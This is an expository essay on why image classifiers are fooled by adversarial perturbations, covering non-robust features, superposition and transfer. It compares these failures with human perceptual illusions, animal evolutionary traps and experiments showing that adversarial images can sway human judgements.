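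### Perturbations that fool only one network

An adversarial example transfers if it also fools a network other than the one it was made for. Ilyas and colleagues attribute transfer to non-robust features that different networks learn from similar data. They trained five network designs on perturbed pictures made for a ResNet-50. The designs that learned more from these pictures were also fooled more often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. Five designs are a small sample, but the pattern is consistent with transfer and learning depending on the same features.

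Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, looked for perturbations that don't transfer. He trained a target network and ten others of the same design on CIFAR-10. He then searched for perturbations that made the target output a wrong label while the ten others kept the correct one. The quantity he minimised was

L(f, x, wrong label) + average over i of L(f_i, x, correct label),

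where L is the loss, f the target network and f_i one of the ten others. To measure transfer, he used a freshly trained network that had played no part in the search.

| Attack | Fools the target | Fools a new network |
|---|---|---|
| Usual method, L∞ limit | 99.6% | 52.1% |
| Nakkiran's method, L∞ limit | 98.6% | 0.8% |
| Usual method, L2 limit | 99.9% | 82.5% |
| Nakkiran's method, L2 limit | 99.3% | 1.7% |

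Nakkiran then repeated the experiment with wrong labels assigned by the fixed rule. The new network got 23.7% of ordinary test pictures right with the usual L∞ perturbations and 2.5% with his own. With his perturbations, the network had learned to match the visible animals to the wrong labels instead, and it gave 75.9% of the test pictures the label that the rule would assign.

These perturbations, which Nakkiran calls bugs, reliably fool one network but contain almost nothing that helps another classify ordinary pictures. The retraining result is harder to interpret because the second part of his formula rewards anything that makes the ten other networks more certain of the correct label. The perturbations may therefore have added non-robust features of the original category, which would have made it easier for the new network to associate that category with the wrong label. The transfer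 result doesn't have this problem, and it is enough to show that the target has weaknesses that similar networks don't share.

Nakkiran also built a classification task whose data, he argues, have no non-robust features under any reasonable definition. Each picture was almost entirely black or almost entirely white, with slight noise in each pixel, and he gave 10% of the pictures the wrong label. A simple linear rule can solve this task even under very large perturbations. Nakkiran trained a ResNet18 on 10,000 of these pictures until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. Changing each pixel by 0.01, on a scale where black and white are 2 apart, was then enough to reverse the network's answer for almost every test picture.

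After one pass through the training data, the network was still robust. To fit the wrong labels later, it had to give different answers to nearly identical pictures, so its output had to change steeply over short distances. Memorising them damaged a rule that was already correct, whereas memorisation in Waterbirds lets a network keep using the background.

Engstrom and colleagues accept both findings. They had not meant to claim that every adversarial example comes from useful features, and the original paper acknowledges in a footnote that some do not. They claim that networks that rely on non-robust features would remain vulnerable even if the bugs were fixed. They add that the black and white squares cause no vulnerability without label noise or overfitting, and that Nakkiran's perturbations are further evidence of a link between transfer and useful features, because they do not transfer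 and a new network learns little from them.

The two sides agree that both kinds exist. They disagree more about the definition of a non-robust feature. Nakkiran objects that it depends on which functions count as features. For any robust feature, one can construct another function that has the same values on all the real data but changes wildly at nearby points, and this function would meet the formulas' criteria for being useful and non-robust. Ilyas and colleagues concede that their formulas are looser than what they have in mind. The experiment with the fixed rule is stricter, since such a contrived function would not help a new network classify ordinary pictures.

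### How common each kind is

To measure the mix, Crawford and colleagues trained four more networks for each one they attacked, differing only in the random seed. They then calculated how far the perturbation changed the four networks' average output, as a fraction of the usual difference in output between ordinary pictures from the two categories. The value is near 1 when the four networks also respond as if the category had changed, and near 0 when only the attacked network does. The researchers call cases near 0 adversarial bugs.

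When perturbations were limited to a very small size, a sizeable share of the successful attacks on standard networks were bugs. Above a certain limit, most attacks changed non-robust features instead. An attacker restricted to small perturbations therefore seems to depend more on the weak spots of an individual network, while one allowed larger perturbations can change cues that several networks share.

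The two kinds also responded differently to ordinary image editing. Crawford and colleagues flipped, cropped and slightly rotated the attacked pictures and shifted their colours, as they had done with the training pictures. Examples from the usual attack kept the attacker's label 95.1% of the time. Examples from a method designed to prevent transfer kept it only 3.9% of the time, and 85.7% went back to the correct label. This fits the idea that a bug is a small, irregular pocket in one network's decision boundary, so a slight edit is enough to move a picture out of it.

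The measure assumes that networks with different seeds learn the same cues. That seems reasonable for image networks of the same design, but the 100 copies of BERT relied on word overlap to very different degrees. A real cue that only one network had learned would count as a bug. The measure would also count a defect as a feature if all five networks shared it because of their common design. Crawford and colleagues expect a continuous range between bugs and features.

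### Superposition

Another explanation concerns how a network stores features. Superposition is the storage of more features in a layer than the layer has dimensions. A layer with 20 dimensions has room for only 20 directions at right angles to one another. If it stores 100 features, many of their directions must overlap, and activating one feature then slightly changes the reading of others. In symbols, the reading for feature j is

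a_j + Σ a_i (v_j · v_i), summed over all the other features i,

where a is how active a feature is and v is its direction. The sum is the interference.

Interference is usually small because most features are inactive in any one input. Suppose 100 features each overlap with the "cat" feature by 0.05. If three of them are fully active in an ordinary picture, they add at most 0.15 to the reading for "cat", which the network can learn to ignore. An attacker who activates all 100 by only 0.1 each adds 0.5. The individual changes may have nothing to do with cats, which could explain why adversarial perturbations tend to look like noise.

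The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Arora et al., 2026) reports that an influential toy model's vulnerability to adversarial attack more than tripled as superposition formed. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) extends this work with a toy network that compresses 100 input features into 20 dimensions and then reconstructs them. An attack succeeds to the extent that it makes the reconstruction worse, so no labels or categories are involved.

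Gorton and Lewis could control superposition in this model by changing how often each feature was active, because a network can pack rarely active features more tightly. More superposition generally made the model more vulnerable, with a correlation of about 0.99 for one type of attack. Adversarial training reduced both vulnerability and superposition. This is evidence that each affects the other, but only in the toy model.

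Even there, vulnerability dipped when the network arranged its features in opposite pairs, and adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their amount of superposition would predict. Both the number of features and their arrangement seem to matter.

Gorton and Lewis could not directly change superposition in a full-sized network, so they compared ImageNet ResNet18s trained against attacks of different strengths. They estimated superposition with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks trained to rebuild a layer's activity from a small number of features. The more robust networks' activity was easier to rebuild, which suggests less superposition. But it might have been easier to rebuild for some other reason, and the comparison can't show that superposition made the standard networks vulnerable.

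They also found that in the ResNet18's last stage, PGD attacks activated 2.8 times as many autoencoder features as ordinary pictures did. Attacks that exploit interference should have this effect. But a one-step attack raised the number of active features by only 2%, and a perturbation could disturb many features without interference causing the wrong label.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used a toy classifier. Each input contains several numbers for each category, and the correct label is the category with the largest total. The network must pass these numbers through a layer with fewer dimensions than there are categories. Because the researchers knew the exact rule, they could check that an attack had changed the network's answer without changing the correct one.

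They proved that the best small perturbation for moving an input from category j to category k is proportional to W_eᵀ(w_k − w_j). W_e is the matrix that maps the input into the narrow layer, and w_j and w_k are the directions in that layer that the network uses to score categories j and k. The perturbation therefore also changes the scores of unrelated categories whose directions overlap with w_k − w_j. Attacks found by PGD closely matched this formula, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match and random perturbations score about 0. When the layer had one dimension for every category, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed.

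Another explanation of transfer, from the same model, is that similar data leads networks to store features in similar ways and so share a weakness. When the input features were independent, networks with different random starting points arranged them differently, and attacks transferred 5% of the time. When the features tended to occur together in a fixed pattern, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement, and 98% of attacks transferred. Transfer alone is therefore weaker evidence that a perturbation contains a useful but brittle cue.

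Stevinson and colleagues looked for similar effects in vision transformers trained on photographs, inserting a narrow layer before the final scores. They used the overlap between category directions to predict how an attack would affect the scores of categories other than the original and the target. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. Accuracy on unattacked pictures was 58.7% with two dimensions and 89.3% with ten.

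The high correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because if all ten scores depend on two numbers, an attack has few ways to change them, and its side effects should be fairly predictable whatever made the network vulnerable. The correlation also describes the pattern of an attack's effects, not how easy the attack is. Arora et al. similarly caution that the formula alone doesn't show that superposition causes the vulnerability. In networks without an added narrow layer, a stronger penalty on large weights raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79 while reducing the number of dimensions the network effectively used from 29 to 6. Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, but not that it is necessary.

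In the small toy-model study *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (August 2026), independent researcher Elimadi tries to connect superposition with non-robust features. The study uses the reconstruction model of Gorton and Lewis with 30 strong input features and 70 weak ones, which Elimadi labels non-robust. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly those 70 features at all four levels of sparsity tested, while standard training dropped none at two of those levels. Elimadi concludes that adversarial training reduces superposition because the network abandons non-robust features and has fewer left to store.

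The result is clean partly because of how Elimadi built the data. The strong features were 30 times as large as the weak ones, so the same proportional error in a strong feature adds 900 times as much to the squared loss. The attacker could change an input by up to a tenth of the average input's size. The strong features mostly determine that size, so a perturbation could easily overwhelm a weak feature. The model also has no labels, so "non-robust" here means small, whereas Ilyas and colleagues use it for features that are predictive but brittle. The proposed link is plausible, but nobody has yet shown it in an image classifier.

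The accounts may be compatible. A brittle pattern could be present in the photographs while superposition determines how easily an attacker can trigger the network's response to it. But they differ on what makes a feature brittle. Ilyas and colleagues argue that brittleness depends on the data and on which perturbations the attacker may use. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature could be robust in one network and brittle in another, depending on how each network stores it. The evidence for the role of the data is stronger because the retraining experiments used real photographs, while the strongest evidence for superposition still comes from toy models.

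### Broken cues and defects of one network

An adversarial example involves a broken cue when it changes something that predicts the label in ordinary inputs. The note on the mug clearly does this. Many examples from the usual PGD attack do too, since a new network trained on them can classify unaltered photographs. Nakkiran's perturbations are better described as defects of one network. A patch could be either, and the same tests would show whether it fools other networks and whether they can learn anything useful from it. Interference from superposition can't be classified in advance, because it comes from how a network stores features but may be common to many networks.

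Even when a perturbation breaks a cue, it does so differently from a cow on sand. Cows sometimes stand on beaches, so a big enough collection of photographs will contain some in which the background conflicts with the animal. The thousand photographs of cows and camels contained 50. A collection of unaltered photographs is very unlikely to contain a perturbation aimed at a particular network, so training on it gives the network almost no evidence against a non-robust feature, however many photographs there are.

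The confidence also has a different source. Sand is evidence only for the label "camel", and a calibrated classifier that relies on the background is as confident as the training data warrant. An attacker can choose any label and keep searching until the confidence is as high as the permitted perturbation allows. High confidence in an adversarial example may therefore be a poor guide to how often the cue matched the label in training.

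Comparing networks doesn't help when they all rely on the background, but it can expose a defect in one of them. Nakkiran's L∞ perturbations fooled a new network less than 1% of the time, so a second network would usually disagree with the first.

A network that withstands every perturbation within the size limit could still classify cows by the ground they stand on, and so misclassify a cow on sand. Grass is a shortcut, but it counts as a robust feature by Ilyas and colleagues' definition because no imperceptible change turns a meadow into a desert.

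## Are perceptual illusions the same kind of error?

Many perceptual illusions seem to come from cues that are usually reliable but mislead in a particular picture or situation, much as sand misleads a classifier about a cow on a beach. Other illusions may come from the way nerve cells respond to light. In at least one famous illusion, it is debatable whether the viewer is wrong at all.

### Perception as inference

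In 1866 the German scientist Hermann von Helmholtz described perception as unconscious inference. *Knowledge in perception and illusion* (Gregory, 1997) explains why he thought inference was necessary. An image on the retina could come from a small object nearby or a large one far away, and the eyes can't register properties such as weight or hardness. The brain has to infer size, distance and these other properties from the image and past experience. Helmholtz thought it did so by generalising from earlier cases, such as those where converging lines went with increasing distance. Such rules have exceptions, so unusual objects produce systematic errors.

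Gregory also compares a perception to a scientific hypothesis, because it goes beyond the data and predicts things that nobody has yet sensed, such as the far side of a cup. He contrasts this view with that of the psychologist James Gibson, who held that the light reaching the eyes already carries enough information to see by and generally denied that illusions occur.

In *Perception and the Representative Design of Psychological Experiments*, Brunswik (1956) defined a perceptual cue's ecological validity as its correlation with the property it indicates, across the situations a person ordinarily meets. This correlation can change from one habitat to another, much as a cue's predictivity depends on the training set.

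Brunswik's doctoral student Stanford Seidner measured the validity of three distance cues, first with 75 samples from magazine pictures and later with 300 pairs of points in photographs of one person's daily surroundings.

| Sign of greater distance | Magazine pictures | Daily scenes, with sky | Daily scenes, without sky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher position in the picture | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| More items between two points | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.15 to 0.22 |
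| Greater brightness | 0.23 | 0.39 | −0.06 |

These cues are weak, since even a correlation of 0.41 accounts for only about 17% of the variation in distance. Brightness was useful only because the sky is bright and Seidner treated the sky as very far away. Among points on objects, brightness did not predict distance.

People nevertheless judge sizes and distances well, because they can combine many cues. Brunswik had a student estimate the size of whatever she was looking at when an assistant stopped her during the day. Over 93 such situations, her estimates correlated at about 0.99 with the measured sizes (both on a logarithmic scale). She was occasionally wrong by a factor of three or more, but these errors barely affected the correlation because the largest size was about 100,000 times the smallest.

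Brunswik argued that a well-adjusted perceiver should rely most on the most valid cues. But in two experiments by his colleagues, people apparently learned a cue that was valid only in the laboratory. The experiments tested how well people judged an object's real size or shape when its distance or tilt changed. The nearer object was always on the same side until a camera swapped the sides in some trials. In those trials, the average score fell to 0.03 for size and −0.12 for shape, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 means people judged only by the image.

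Ordinary photographs don't have this effect, so Brunswik concluded that the side had become a cue to depth. The observers had come to rely on position, as the network did with the stars and moons. In some further trials with an untilted shape, people saw a tilt of two or three degrees that soon faded. A trained classifier with fixed parameters would have kept making the error.

### The checker-shadow image

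Edward Adelson's checker-shadow image, published in 1995, shows a checkerboard with a cylinder casting a shadow across it. Tile A is a dark tile in the light, and tile B is a light tile in the shadow. Both are exactly the same grey on the page, yet A looks much darker.

Wandell, in *Seeing*, gives a simplified formula for the light that comes from a point on a surface:

intensity = illumination × reflectance.

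Suppose light tiles reflect 60% of the light and dark tiles 30%, and the shadow halves the illumination from 100 to 50. Tile A, a dark tile outside the shadow, then sends 100 × 0.3 = 30 units to the eye, and tile B, a light tile inside it, sends 50 × 0.6 = 30. A viewer can't tell from the intensities alone which tile is lighter.

Tiles A and B each send 30 units of light, but comparing them with their neighbours reveals that their reflectances differ. A's neighbours are light tiles in full light, which send 60 units, so A is half as bright as they are. B's neighbours are dark tiles in shadow, which send 15, so B is twice as bright as they are. Neighbouring tiles usually receive about the same illumination, so the ratio of their brightness is usually close to the ratio of their reflectances.

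Adelson's explanation, hosted by the MIT Perceptual Science Group, lists other cues that support the same interpretation. Shadows often have soft edges and painted patterns sharp ones, so vision tends to discount gradual changes in brightness. Edges that cross where four tiles meet usually indicate a painted pattern, and the visible cylinder explains the shadow.

None of these cues misleads the viewer about the scene, where B is a light tile. Someone who went by intensity alone would misjudge it. Adelson therefore regards the effect as a success of the visual system, whose job is to identify surfaces, not to measure light. Bach, in *Adelson's Checker-shadow illusion*, similarly notes that people asked which square is brighter sensibly judge the material.

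Whether a perceptual illusion is an error depends on which property the viewer is supposed to judge. Gregory finds "illusion" extraordinarily hard to define and suggests limiting the term to systematic differences from simple measurements with instruments such as rulers and light meters. By that standard the checker-shadow image is an illusion, because the two tiles look different but a light meter would give the same reading for both. But if the target property is the shade of the tiles in the scene, the viewer is right. The cat with an elephant's skin raised the same difficulty.

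### The hollow mask

In the hollow-mask illusion the viewer is clearly wrong, because the inside of a mask looks like an ordinary face that bulges towards them. If the mask turns, this error about depth causes an error about motion. The face seems to turn the opposite way, because the visual system takes the nose to be closer than the cheeks when it is farther away, and interprets their movement accordingly.

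Hoffmann and Sebald (2007) describe the illusion as a conflict between two sources of information. The features visible to a single eye indicate a face, and faces are convex, but the small differences between the two eyes' views indicate a hollow surface. Gregory reports that the mask looks convex until the viewer comes within about a metre, and that its apparent shape flips each time the viewer crosses that distance.

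Suppose only one face-like surface in 10,000 is hollow, and from three metres away the difference between the eyes' views favours "hollow" by 100 to 1. An ideal reasoner looking at a hollow face would then put the odds at about 100 to 1 that it is convex, and so be 99% sure of the wrong answer. The difference between the views is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the distance, so at one metre it is nine times as large. If the evidence for "hollow" rises to 100,000 to 1, the odds become 10 to 1 that the face is hollow.

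The invented odds illustrate how past experience can outweigh accurate binocular information. Researchers have also asked which experience matters. Gregory emphasises knowledge of faces and notes that the illusion is weaker when the mask is upside down, but he also notes a weaker tendency to see any object as convex. Hill and Johnston (2007), in *The hollow-face illusion*, argue that the general preference for convexity causes the illusion and that a familiar face in its usual orientation, shading and colouring greatly strengthens it. Photographic negatives, which reverse light and dark, reduced the illusion but did not remove it.

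Of the illusions considered here, the hollow-face illusion is the most similar to misclassifying a cow on sand. Almost every face pattern the viewer has seen was on a convex surface, but this one is on a hollow surface. As in the cow photograph, the input also contains a cue for the right answer, but that cue has too little influence.

### Low contrast and slow movement

In *Motion illusions as optimal percepts*, Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson (2002) derive several motion illusions from the assumptions that local image measurements are noisy and that slow movements are more common than fast ones. Because of the noise, several velocities could have produced the same measurements. The likelihood is the probability of the measurements given each possible velocity. The prior is the probability of each velocity before any measurement, and in this model it is a bell curve centred on zero. Following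 Bayes' rule, the model multiplies the likelihood by the prior and chooses the velocity with the highest product as its estimate.

For movement along a single line, the calculation is short. Let G be the sum of the squared differences in brightness between neighbouring points in the pattern. If σ is the size of the noise, the likelihood is a bell curve around the true speed v with a width of σ/√G. Lowering the contrast shrinks all the brightness differences but not the noise, so a third of the contrast makes the likelihood three times as wide. If σ_p is the width of the prior, the estimate is

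v × G / (G + σ²/σ_p²).

Suppose σ²/σ_p² is 1 and G is 9 at full contrast. Since G depends on squared differences, cutting the contrast to a third reduces G from 9 to 1.

| Contrast | G | Estimated speed, as a share of the true speed |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 9 | 90% |
| One third | 1 | 50% |
| One ninth | 0.11 | 10% |

At low contrast the measurements rule out few speeds, so the prior largely determines the estimate and pulls it towards zero. People do judge a faint striped pattern to be moving more slowly than a strong one at the same speed. Weiss and colleagues mention that this may be why drivers tend to speed up in fog.

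The model also explains an error in perceived direction. When a thin, slanted rhombus moves horizontally, people see horizontal movement at high contrast but diagonal movement at low contrast. A fat rhombus seems to move horizontally in both cases. A straight edge shows only the movement at right angles to itself. Two edges with very different slopes together determine the velocity, but two nearly parallel edges leave a wide range of possible velocities, and the slowest of these are diagonal.

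As a rough illustration, suppose the perpendiculars to the rhombus's edges lie 40° and 50° from its path. With strong edges (G is 1,000 for each slope) and σ²/σ_p² still equal to 1, the two-dimensional version of the formula gives an estimated direction that is off by 2°. At a tenth of the contrast, the error grows to 37°. For a fatter rhombus, with perpendiculars at 15° and 75°, the error at the lower contrast is only 3°.

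Weiss and colleagues showed three people a series of faint rhombuses ranging from thin to fat, and the model closely matched the directions they reported. The model has one adjustable number, the ratio of σ to σ_p. Whatever its value, the model cannot predict that people will be more accurate about thin rhombuses than fat ones, so that result would have contradicted it.

However, the researchers set that number by hand for each experiment and had no direct evidence for their prior. They suggested estimating the prior from real-world movements, as Seidner had done for distance cues. Without such a measurement, the fit to the illusions shows that a preference for slow movement would explain them, but not that slow movement is common enough to justify that preference. One earlier study found that faint patterns seemed faster than strong ones when they flickered more than eight times a second,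 though its author later failed to reproduce the result with a different method.

If the prior is accurate, the illusion is a different kind of error from reliance on a shortcut. An observer who corrected for it would see fast, faint objects more accurately but would misjudge the more common slow ones. There was no such trade-off for the ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds, because a rule based on the bird would have worked better on every kind of background.

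### Supernormal stimuli and evolutionary traps

Animals make similar errors with cues that they use because of evolution as well as learning. The Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen found that an artificial object, called a supernormal stimulus, can attract an animal more strongly than the natural one. Herring gull chicks peck at the red spot on a parent's bill to get food, but in his experiments a thin red rod with white bands drew more pecks than a realistic model of a gull's head. Tinbergen also described an oystercatcher that preferred an enormous artificial egg to its own.

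A preference for larger eggs does no harm while all eggs are roughly the same size, so there has been little selection pressure to limit it. The oystercatcher's response keeps growing when eggs are larger than the natural range, similar to how a ReLU network's scores keep growing when an input moves far from the training data.

Other animals make mistakes because their environment has changed. Schlaepfer, Runge and Sherman (2002), in *Ecological and evolutionary traps*, use the term "evolutionary trap" for cases where a cue that animals use to make a decision stops being associated with its normal outcome, typically after people have suddenly altered the environment. If the decision is about where to live, the trap is called an ecological trap. In the worst cases, the cues that used to accompany the best option come to accompany the worst one, and animals then prefer the worst option (Robertson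 and Blumstein, 2019). In the example of the thousand cow and camel photographs, the counterpart is the source where the background agreed with the label only 5% of the time.

*Beetles on the Bottle* (Gwynne and Rentz, 1983) describes male Australian jewel beetles trying to mate with brown beer bottles. It suggests that the colour of the glass and the light reflected by its small bumps attracted the males, because a female's wing cases look similar. According to KUNC's *The Love That Dared Not Speak Its Name* (2013), the researchers ran a test by laying four bottles on open ground. Within 30 minutes two of the bottles had attracted beetles, and six males mounted them in all. None left until the researchers removed it, and one male stayed on its bottle while ants bit its genitals.

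The test shows that bottles attract the males, but not whether colour or the bumps matter more. Testing smooth brown bottles and bumpy green ones would separate the two. The beetles' persistence is a good example of a response that continues despite evidence against the cue.

A population can evolve out of an evolutionary trap, but a deployed classifier cannot correct itself this way. Male beetles that waste time trying to mate with bottles presumably leave fewer offspring, so the population may become more selective over many generations. Schlaepfer and colleagues warn that a population may die out before it adapts.

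### Are illusions out-of-distribution errors?

*Optical Illusions are Out of Distribution Errors*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, argues that illusions are the biological model for this kind of failure. According to the post, the visual cortex learns from real scenes to summarise what the eyes take in. The summary depends on assumptions, and an illusion is an adversarial input that violates one of them.

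The claim that illusions arise from unfamiliar stimuli fits the hollow mask, since few people have seen many hollow faces. It fits motion illusions poorly, because faint moving objects are common on any foggy day, and an ideal observer would misjudge some of them even if its prior matched the world exactly. Cast shadows are also familiar, so with the checker-shadow image the unusual part is being asked about the grey on the page.

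A commenter who found the comparison interesting but was not fully convinced raised three difficulties. Attackers can make a classifier output seemingly arbitrary wrong labels, whereas illusions produce a small set of errors that people can interpret. Some adversarial inputs are very hard to detect, but most illusions are easy to catch. Researchers also seem to find a slightly harder class of adversarial inputs whenever they deal with one, while a complete list of illusions seems possible.

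The number of known illusions is weak evidence because people have mostly found them by accident or by trial and error, while an attacker with access to a network can compute how every pixel affects a score. Illusions are also less well understood than the commenter implies, since Gregory writes that many have no established explanation.

Illusions may seem easy to catch partly because people don't notice the hard ones. A reply to the commenter says that most illusions "we are aware of" are easy to catch. People would probably not know about an error that everyone shared and no ordinary measurement exposed. The post gives the related example of the blind spot in each eye, which can go unnoticed because vision fills it in.

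The reply also argues that adversarial inputs resemble illusions that affect only some people, because they mostly fool one particular model and stop working when the image is transformed. That describes Nakkiran's perturbations well, but the usual attacks often fooled other networks and mostly survived cropping and flipping.

The commenter's point about arbitrary labels is the hardest to answer. The checker-shadow image can make a viewer misjudge a tile's shade of grey, but no known arrangement of shadows makes the tile look like an unrelated object, such as a toaster. The cue determines the error, just as sand does when a classifier calls a cow standing on it a camel. Illusions are therefore much more like ordinary cue conflicts than like imperceptible perturbations that produce whatever label an attacker chooses.

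### Illusions from neural wiring

Some illusions may be explainable without reference to what cues usually indicate. In a chapter on lightness illusions, Adelson describes cells that respond to light at the centre of a small region and are inhibited by light around it. These cells compare a point with its neighbours, which helps explain why a grey patch looks lighter on a dark background. The physicist Ernst Mach proposed such a mechanism partly because of Mach bands, the illusory light and dark bands that people see where a gradual change in brightness suddenly becomes steeper or flatter.

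Gregory gives the café wall as another example. Rows of black and white tiles, each shifted by half a tile, seem to form long wedges although the lines between them are parallel. The effect disappears when the lines are brighter than the white tiles or darker than the black ones. The pattern contains no perspective or other depth cues, so Gregory attributes the effect to disturbed neural signals rather than mistaken knowledge.

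The two types of explanation often make the same prediction. Comparing a tile with its neighbours is a sensible way to infer reflectance, but it is also what the cells do automatically, so the checker-shadow image alone can't show which explanation is right. The two explanations may also be compatible, since evolution could have favoured this wiring because it helps in judging surfaces. Both types of explanation also fit motion illusions. In a commentary on the paper by Weiss and colleagues, Wilson Geisler notes that researchers had typically attributed these illusions to imprecise neural mechanisms.

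A 1936 experiment that Brunswik describes gives some evidence for learned cues. Kai von Fieandt hung a light grey disc in a round opening in a board and shaded only the disc, so that the shadow's edge fell in the gap, where nobody could see it. The disc looked dark grey. When he enlarged the shadow until its blurred edge fell on the board, the disc looked much lighter.

Von Fieandt then repeated the change many times, stopping at a point where only a small tip of shadow showed on the board. Over 80 trials with eight people, the disc came to look lighter whenever the tip was visible. To check that people were using the tip, he mixed in trials with a disc that really was dark grey. The display with the tip was the same at the end as at the beginning, so a fixed response to local contrast can't explain why the disc came to look lighter. But the group was small, and the effect had largely faded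 by a test soon afterwards.

The inference account also has difficulty explaining why perception sometimes shifts away from what people expect. When two objects weigh the same, the smaller one feels heavier. If people simply combined the evidence with their experience that larger things weigh more, the larger one should feel heavier, just as the prior for slow movement makes things look slower. Gregory attributes the illusion to people preparing their muscles for a heavier load than the larger object turns out to be. Brunswik and a colleague produced a similar effect by placing the heavier of two weights more often on one side. When the weights were then equal, people tended to call the one on the other side heavier. In both cases a usually reliable cue causes the error, but apparently by setting a standard for comparison rather than by serving as evidence about the weight.

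### Seeing after measuring

In the Müller-Lyer illusion, a line with outward-pointing arrowheads looks shorter than an equally long line whose arrowheads point inward. Gregory attributes the effect to perspective, arguing that the arrowheads resemble the edges of walls and ceilings at the corners of buildings and rooms, so they trigger a correction for distance that is wrong for a flat drawing. He reports that the distortion disappears when people view real corners in depth.

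Someone can measure the two lines, know they are equal, and even know what causes the illusion, yet still see one as longer. Gregory concludes that the knowledge used in perception is largely separate from what people can state and reason about. He suggests that this separation has advantages, because perception has to work in a fraction of a second and people would miss anything unexpected if their beliefs determined what they saw.

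The shaded disc is a starker case. It still looked dark grey even when the observer could see the shadow that the apparatus cast on the wall behind it, which showed that the disc was shaded. Brunswik called this the "stupidity" of perception.

What people see may conflict with how they act, as well as with what they know. Goodale's *Fast Actions are Resistent to the Hollow-face Illusion* reports that people's rapid hand movements towards a hollow mask resisted the illusion even while they saw a convex face. Information about the true shape had evidently reached some part of the brain without changing what they saw.

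How vividly a person sees something is therefore a poor measure of how sure they are of it. Someone who has measured the Müller-Lyer lines can still see one as longer while being certain that they are equal. An ordinary image classifier has only one set of probabilities to represent both how something looks and what it believes, so when a cue misleads it, it has no separate judgement to overrule the error.

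## Are people and machines fooled by the same images?

People and machines are fooled by the same images to some extent. Perturbations made to fool standard networks push people's answers slightly in the same direction, and perturbations made with adversarially trained networks can change what most people report seeing. But some images that a network classifies just as it would a photograph are unrecognisable to people. The percentages from these experiments are hard to compare because the researchers gave people very different tasks.

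### A brief glimpse

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) showed 38 people photographs for 63 milliseconds each (71 in some sessions), each followed by ten flashes of high-contrast noise. The participants then chose between two labels: cat or dog, spider or snake, or broccoli or cabbage. People given so little time make mistakes even on unaltered photographs, so a small effect of the perturbation can show up in the error rate.

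The researchers couldn't compute gradients for a human brain, so they designed each perturbation to fool ten networks at once, hoping it would also fool people. They also blurred the networks' input towards the edges, as the eye does. The perturbations changed colour values by up to 32 on a scale of 0 to 255. People could notice a change this large, but it generally didn't affect what they thought the image showed if they had time to look.

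Any visible noise might make a briefly seen cat harder to recognise, so the researchers also added the same perturbations upside down, which keeps the amount and kind of noise but destroys its match with the picture. The flipped perturbations changed the answers of two other networks on fewer than 1.5% of the images, while the unflipped ones succeeded 57% to 89% of the time. People also made more mistakes with the unflipped ones, by 4 to 9 percentage points according to *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), which reports the same experiment.

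In another condition, neither of the labels offered was correct. For example, people might see an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" by up to 40 steps and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". For all three pairs of labels, they chose the label the perturbation favoured more than half the time. This is better evidence than the error rate, because noise that merely hid the aeroplane would not favour either answer. The bias was clear in faster answers but not statistically significant in the slowest third.

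Veerabadran and colleagues acknowledge that the unflipped perturbations may have increased errors partly by covering up the details that distinguish a cat from a dog. When they let about 50 people look at the images for as long as they liked, the error rate was 13.5% with the unflipped perturbations and 8.9% with the flipped ones.

### Small perturbations and unlimited time

Veerabadran and colleagues then used much smaller perturbations, of 2 to 16 steps, and set no time limit. People saw two altered versions of one photograph side by side and chose the one that looked more like a named object. About 390 people took part in each of three such experiments.

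In the most informative of the three, one version of an omelette picture might be perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". Participants judged which version looked more like a cat in some blocks of trials, and which looked more like a truck in others. Someone who always picked the more distorted version would be right on one question and wrong on the other, so distortion alone can't produce a bias here.

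With the smallest perturbations, people chose the version the perturbation favoured 52% of the time. A network that wasn't used to make the perturbations chose it 85.3% of the time. Averaged over all four perturbation sizes, people chose the favoured version about 5 to 7 percentage points more often than the 50% expected from guessing.

Forced choices can reveal a very weak influence. Suppose a person's impression of how cat-like each picture is varies randomly from moment to moment. If the difference between the two impressions averages only a twentieth of its standard deviation, the person will choose the favoured picture 52% of the time. Over 100 choices, this would be indistinguishable from guessing, because chance typically moves the result by 5 points, but over 10,000 choices chance moves it by only half a point. Each participant made 96 choices, excluding attention checks, so the experiment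 as a whole could detect an influence that no single participant would notice.

Elsayed and Mozer (2024) report in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* that participants typically felt their choices were arbitrary and that they still saw the original object clearly. Other participants, who only had to classify single pictures, made relatively few errors even with perturbations of 16 steps.

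This differs from the failure in networks, which give the wrong label with high confidence even though the right one is available. A person who recognizes a perturbed omelette as an omelette, but judges it 52% likely to be the more cat-like of two pictures, has not misperceived anything. If the perturbation does add a trace of the patterns that go with cats, that person is also well calibrated.

### Guessing the machine's label

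Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, asked people to predict how a network had labeled some pictures, after telling them that a machine had given the pictures surprising labels. The eight experiments had 1,800 participants in total, who could look at each picture until they answered. Many of the pictures were the fooling images that Nguyen and colleagues had evolved. Others included handwritten digits with altered pixels, photographs with a patch of noise in one corner, and computer models of objects with misleading surface textures.

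When people chose between the network's label for a fooling image and a random label from the same set, they picked the network's label 74% of the time. Zhou and Firestone mostly reported the share of participants who matched the network more often than chance, which was 98% in the first experiment and above 80% in all the others. They concluded that human intuition is a reliable guide to how machines classify such images.

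Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) object in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* that this figure measures how many people agree with the network at all, not how much they agree. They calculated the average agreement from the same data.

| Task | People above chance | Average agreement | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
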